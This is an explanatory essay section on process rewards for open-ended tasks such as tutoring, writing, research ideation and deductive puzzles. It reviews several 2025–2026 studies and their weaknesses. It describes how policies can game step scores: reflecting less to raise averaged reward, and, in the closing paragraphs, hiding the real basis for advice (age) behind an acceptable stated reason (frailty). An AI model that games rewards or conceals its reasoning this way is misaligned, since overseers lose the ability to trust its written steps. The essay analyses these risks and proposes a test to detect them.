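If the steps are clear and completions are cheap, they use rollouts. One example is how engaging a mathematical explanation is. The researchers first calibrate a judge model *J* on a few human ratings. From each step *t*, a model then writes *M* completions, the judge reads the resulting full answers, and the step counts as good if more than half of them pass:

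$$r_t = \mathbb{1}\left[\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbb{1}\big[J(y^{(m)}) = \text{pass}\big] > \frac{1}{2}\right]$$

This resembles the rollout method that Wang's team used in mathematics, except that the judge's approval replaces the known answer. The chance that the final answer is correct was undefined for the surgical advice, but the chance that the judge will approve it can be estimated for any task. The judge evaluates only finished advice as a whole, so the label for step 3 is how often it approves advice that starts with steps 1 to 3, rather than a score it gave to step 3 itself.

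Suppose 5 of 10 completions pass when they start after step 2, and 8 of 10 pass when they start after step 3. The developer has learned that step 3 makes approval more likely, which a single verdict on a finished answer would not show. The judge may approve because step 3 gives weight to the man's wishes, or because it leads to firmer conclusions, which the judge favors. More completions would measure the judge's preference more precisely but would not show which explanation is right. The step scores still depend on a holistic judgement at the end of each completion, so the biases in that judgement still affect them.

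The threshold also discards information about how a step changed the chance of approval. A step that cuts the chance from 90 to 60 percent still gets a good label, while one that raises it from 10 to 40 percent gets a bad one. A policy could therefore receive credit for a harmful step that followed a strong start.

For conversations between a tutor and a student, completions are hard to produce because someone has to supply the student's replies, so the judge scores the conversation so far instead. This lets the judge see the step in context, but Shen and colleagues expect noisier labels and suggest careful calibration or several judges. The judge may also give the tutor's new question a high score because the earlier part of the lesson went well.

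Ordinary question answering often has no clear steps, so the researchers score unfinished answers with a reward model trained on complete ones. They criticise earlier methods for the same mismatch between training and use, and offer their own method only as an approximation. Excellent surgical advice might open with a patient's risk of dying within three months, but the reward model may give that sentence a low score because it would be a poor complete answer. A language model that chooses each sentence by these scores may select openings that already sound like conclusions.

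The researchers tested the graders by having them choose among several candidate steps while an untrained model wrote its answer. Engagement ratings for mathematics rose from 0.51 to 0.72, and helpfulness ratings for general answers rose from 0.58 to 0.67. Mathematical accuracy, which has an answer key, stayed at about 0.70 when the grader selected for engagement. Selecting for accuracy instead raised accuracy from 0.69 to 0.76 but lowered engagement to 0.47.

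These results show that the graders can steer a model towards what they measure. The results are weaker evidence that the answers improved, because a calibrated judge model supplied the engagement ratings and trained reward models supplied the helpfulness ratings. Shen and colleagues supplement these ratings with human evaluation and checks by other models. The baseline model wrote one candidate at a time, with no selection. Choosing the best of several complete answers might have raised the ratings as much, so the experiment doesn't isolate the value of scoring steps.

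### Rewarding reflection in writing

A language model can learn to write out its doubts about a draft before it gives the final text. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) treat each of these reflections as a step. A judge model checks whether the reflection finds a real problem, whether the proposed change fits the task's rubric and whether the final text includes the change. A reflection scores +1 if it passes all three checks and −1 otherwise, and the process reward *R*<sub>p</sub> is the average of these scores.

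The judge also compares the finished text with a reference text, giving an answer reward *R*<sub>a</sub> of 1 for a win, 0.5 for a draw and 0 for a loss. The total is

$$R = \begin{cases}\alpha R_a + (1-\alpha)R_p & \text{if } R_a > 0\\ 0 & \text{if } R_a = 0\end{cases}$$

where α sets the weight on the final text. A text that loses earns nothing for its reflections, which stops the policy from profiting by polishing them while the writing stays bad. But the rule has an odd consequence. With equal weights, a text that draws with the reference while all its reflections fail earns 0.25 − 0.5 = −0.25, so the policy would have done better to write a text that lost.

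Training on both the process reward and the answer reward raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks, to 83.8, versus 82.2 with the answer reward alone. Most of the improvement came earlier, when training the model to imitate worked examples raised its score from 71.8 to 80.7. On a set of translation tasks, the process reward slightly improved accuracy and slightly lowered fluency. WritingBench also relies on a judge model with a checklist, so biases shared among judge models could explain some of the small gain on that benchmark.

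The process reward also shortened the written reasoning by about 20 percent, which Liu, Zhang and colleagues attribute to fewer redundant reflections. Averaging the scores also gives the policy an incentive to reflect less. If a writer considers four problems and has a 70 percent chance of handling each one well, the expected average is 0.4. If the same writer mentions only one easy correction with a 95 percent chance of success, it is 0.9. The shorter reasoning could therefore come from less redundancy or from fewer attempts at difficult revisions.

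Of the three checks, the one with the firmest evidence is whether the model made a change it had planned. A grader can compare the plan with the final text, even if nobody can say whether the change improved the story. A developer could apply the same check to the surgical advice. If the model writes that the man's wish to stay at home should decide the matter, the recommendation should reflect that wish.

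### Rewarding exploration in research proposals

In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science*, Kargupta, Cucerzan and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write research proposals from the titles of grants funded by the US National Science Foundation. The model takes up to five actions, such as searching the literature, staging a debate between experts or reversing a common assumption, and chooses how adventurous each one should be.

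The outcome reward combines judge-model scores for the proposal's novelty, feasibility and relevance. The process reward scores each action on whether it opened a new direction and how much it contributed to the final proposal. For the final evaluation, different models compared each proposal with a plan reconstructed from the funded project. One, trained on citation data, predicted which of the two would have more impact, and another judged originality using related papers.

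| Agent and reward | Predicted impact (% won) | Originality (% won) |
|---|---|---|
| Adventurousness levels, outcome only | 29.9 | 56.3 |
| Adventurousness levels, outcome and process | 26.2 | 61.6 |
| No levels, outcome only | 24.9 | 46.6 |
| No levels, outcome and process | 2.1 | 6.5 |

With the adventurousness levels, adding the process reward raised the win rate for originality by 5.29 points and lowered the win rate for predicted impact by 3.69 points. The proposals also covered a narrower range of research approaches. With fewer than 500 test grants, chance could explain either change in win rate. If the changes are real, they suggest that the policy learned to produce what the step scores rewarded, but that other qualities got somewhat worse.

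For example, in a proposal for improving online lectures with AI, the model trained on both rewards suggested planting deliberate errors for students to find. Kargupta and colleagues found the idea distinctive, but the proposal also contained unverifiable numerical claims and poorly grounded measures of success.

Chance cannot explain the simpler agent's collapse. Before training, it won 2.3 percent of the comparisons on impact and 6.5 percent on originality, so adding the step reward almost exactly cancelled the gains from outcome training. The same judge questions can evidently help one agent and badly hurt another on the same task.

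The evaluation is more independent than in the writing study because the models that judged the results had not supplied the rewards. But these models are still imperfect substitutes for researchers. On a sample of proposals, people agreed with the impact model 76.7 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 80.0 percent of the time. For originality, the figures were 72.4 and 86.7 percent. A citation prediction also estimates how much attention the research community will give an idea, which may be less than an unusual idea deserves.

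### When rewards fail to improve the reasoning

Training can fail even when every problem has an exact answer. In *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning*, Liu, Dhole and colleagues (2025) trained models on puzzles that need no outside knowledge. In one set, the model reads price comparisons between restaurant dishes and works out what one dish costs. If the researchers removed a necessary comparison, the correct answer is "Unknown".

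Training on final answers can collapse on the hardest puzzles. If every rollout is wrong, all of them receive the same reward, and GRPO has no difference to learn from. Adding a correct worked solution to each group of rollouts created a difference in reward, which stabilised training and improved the models' reasoning. Step scores might also help, because one wrong solution may get further than another before its first mistake. But if nearly every attempt goes wrong at the first step, the step scores will be nearly the same too.

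Step scores could also change what a model writes without changing how it reaches its answers. Ought's argument for supervising process relied on people understanding a plan and its parts. But a language model can leave out the part of its reasoning that determined its answer, and a grader that reads only the written steps would not notice the omission.

Suppose a model gives less weight to an extra year of life for older patients, and a grader marks that reasoning down. The model might change its advice, or it might give the same advice and cite frailty instead. Either change would improve its step scores. To tell them apart, a developer could give the model two patients who are equally frail, have the same outlook and want the same things, but are 66 and 86 years old. If the advice differs while both explanations mention only frailty, the step scores have taught the model to hide its reasoning.
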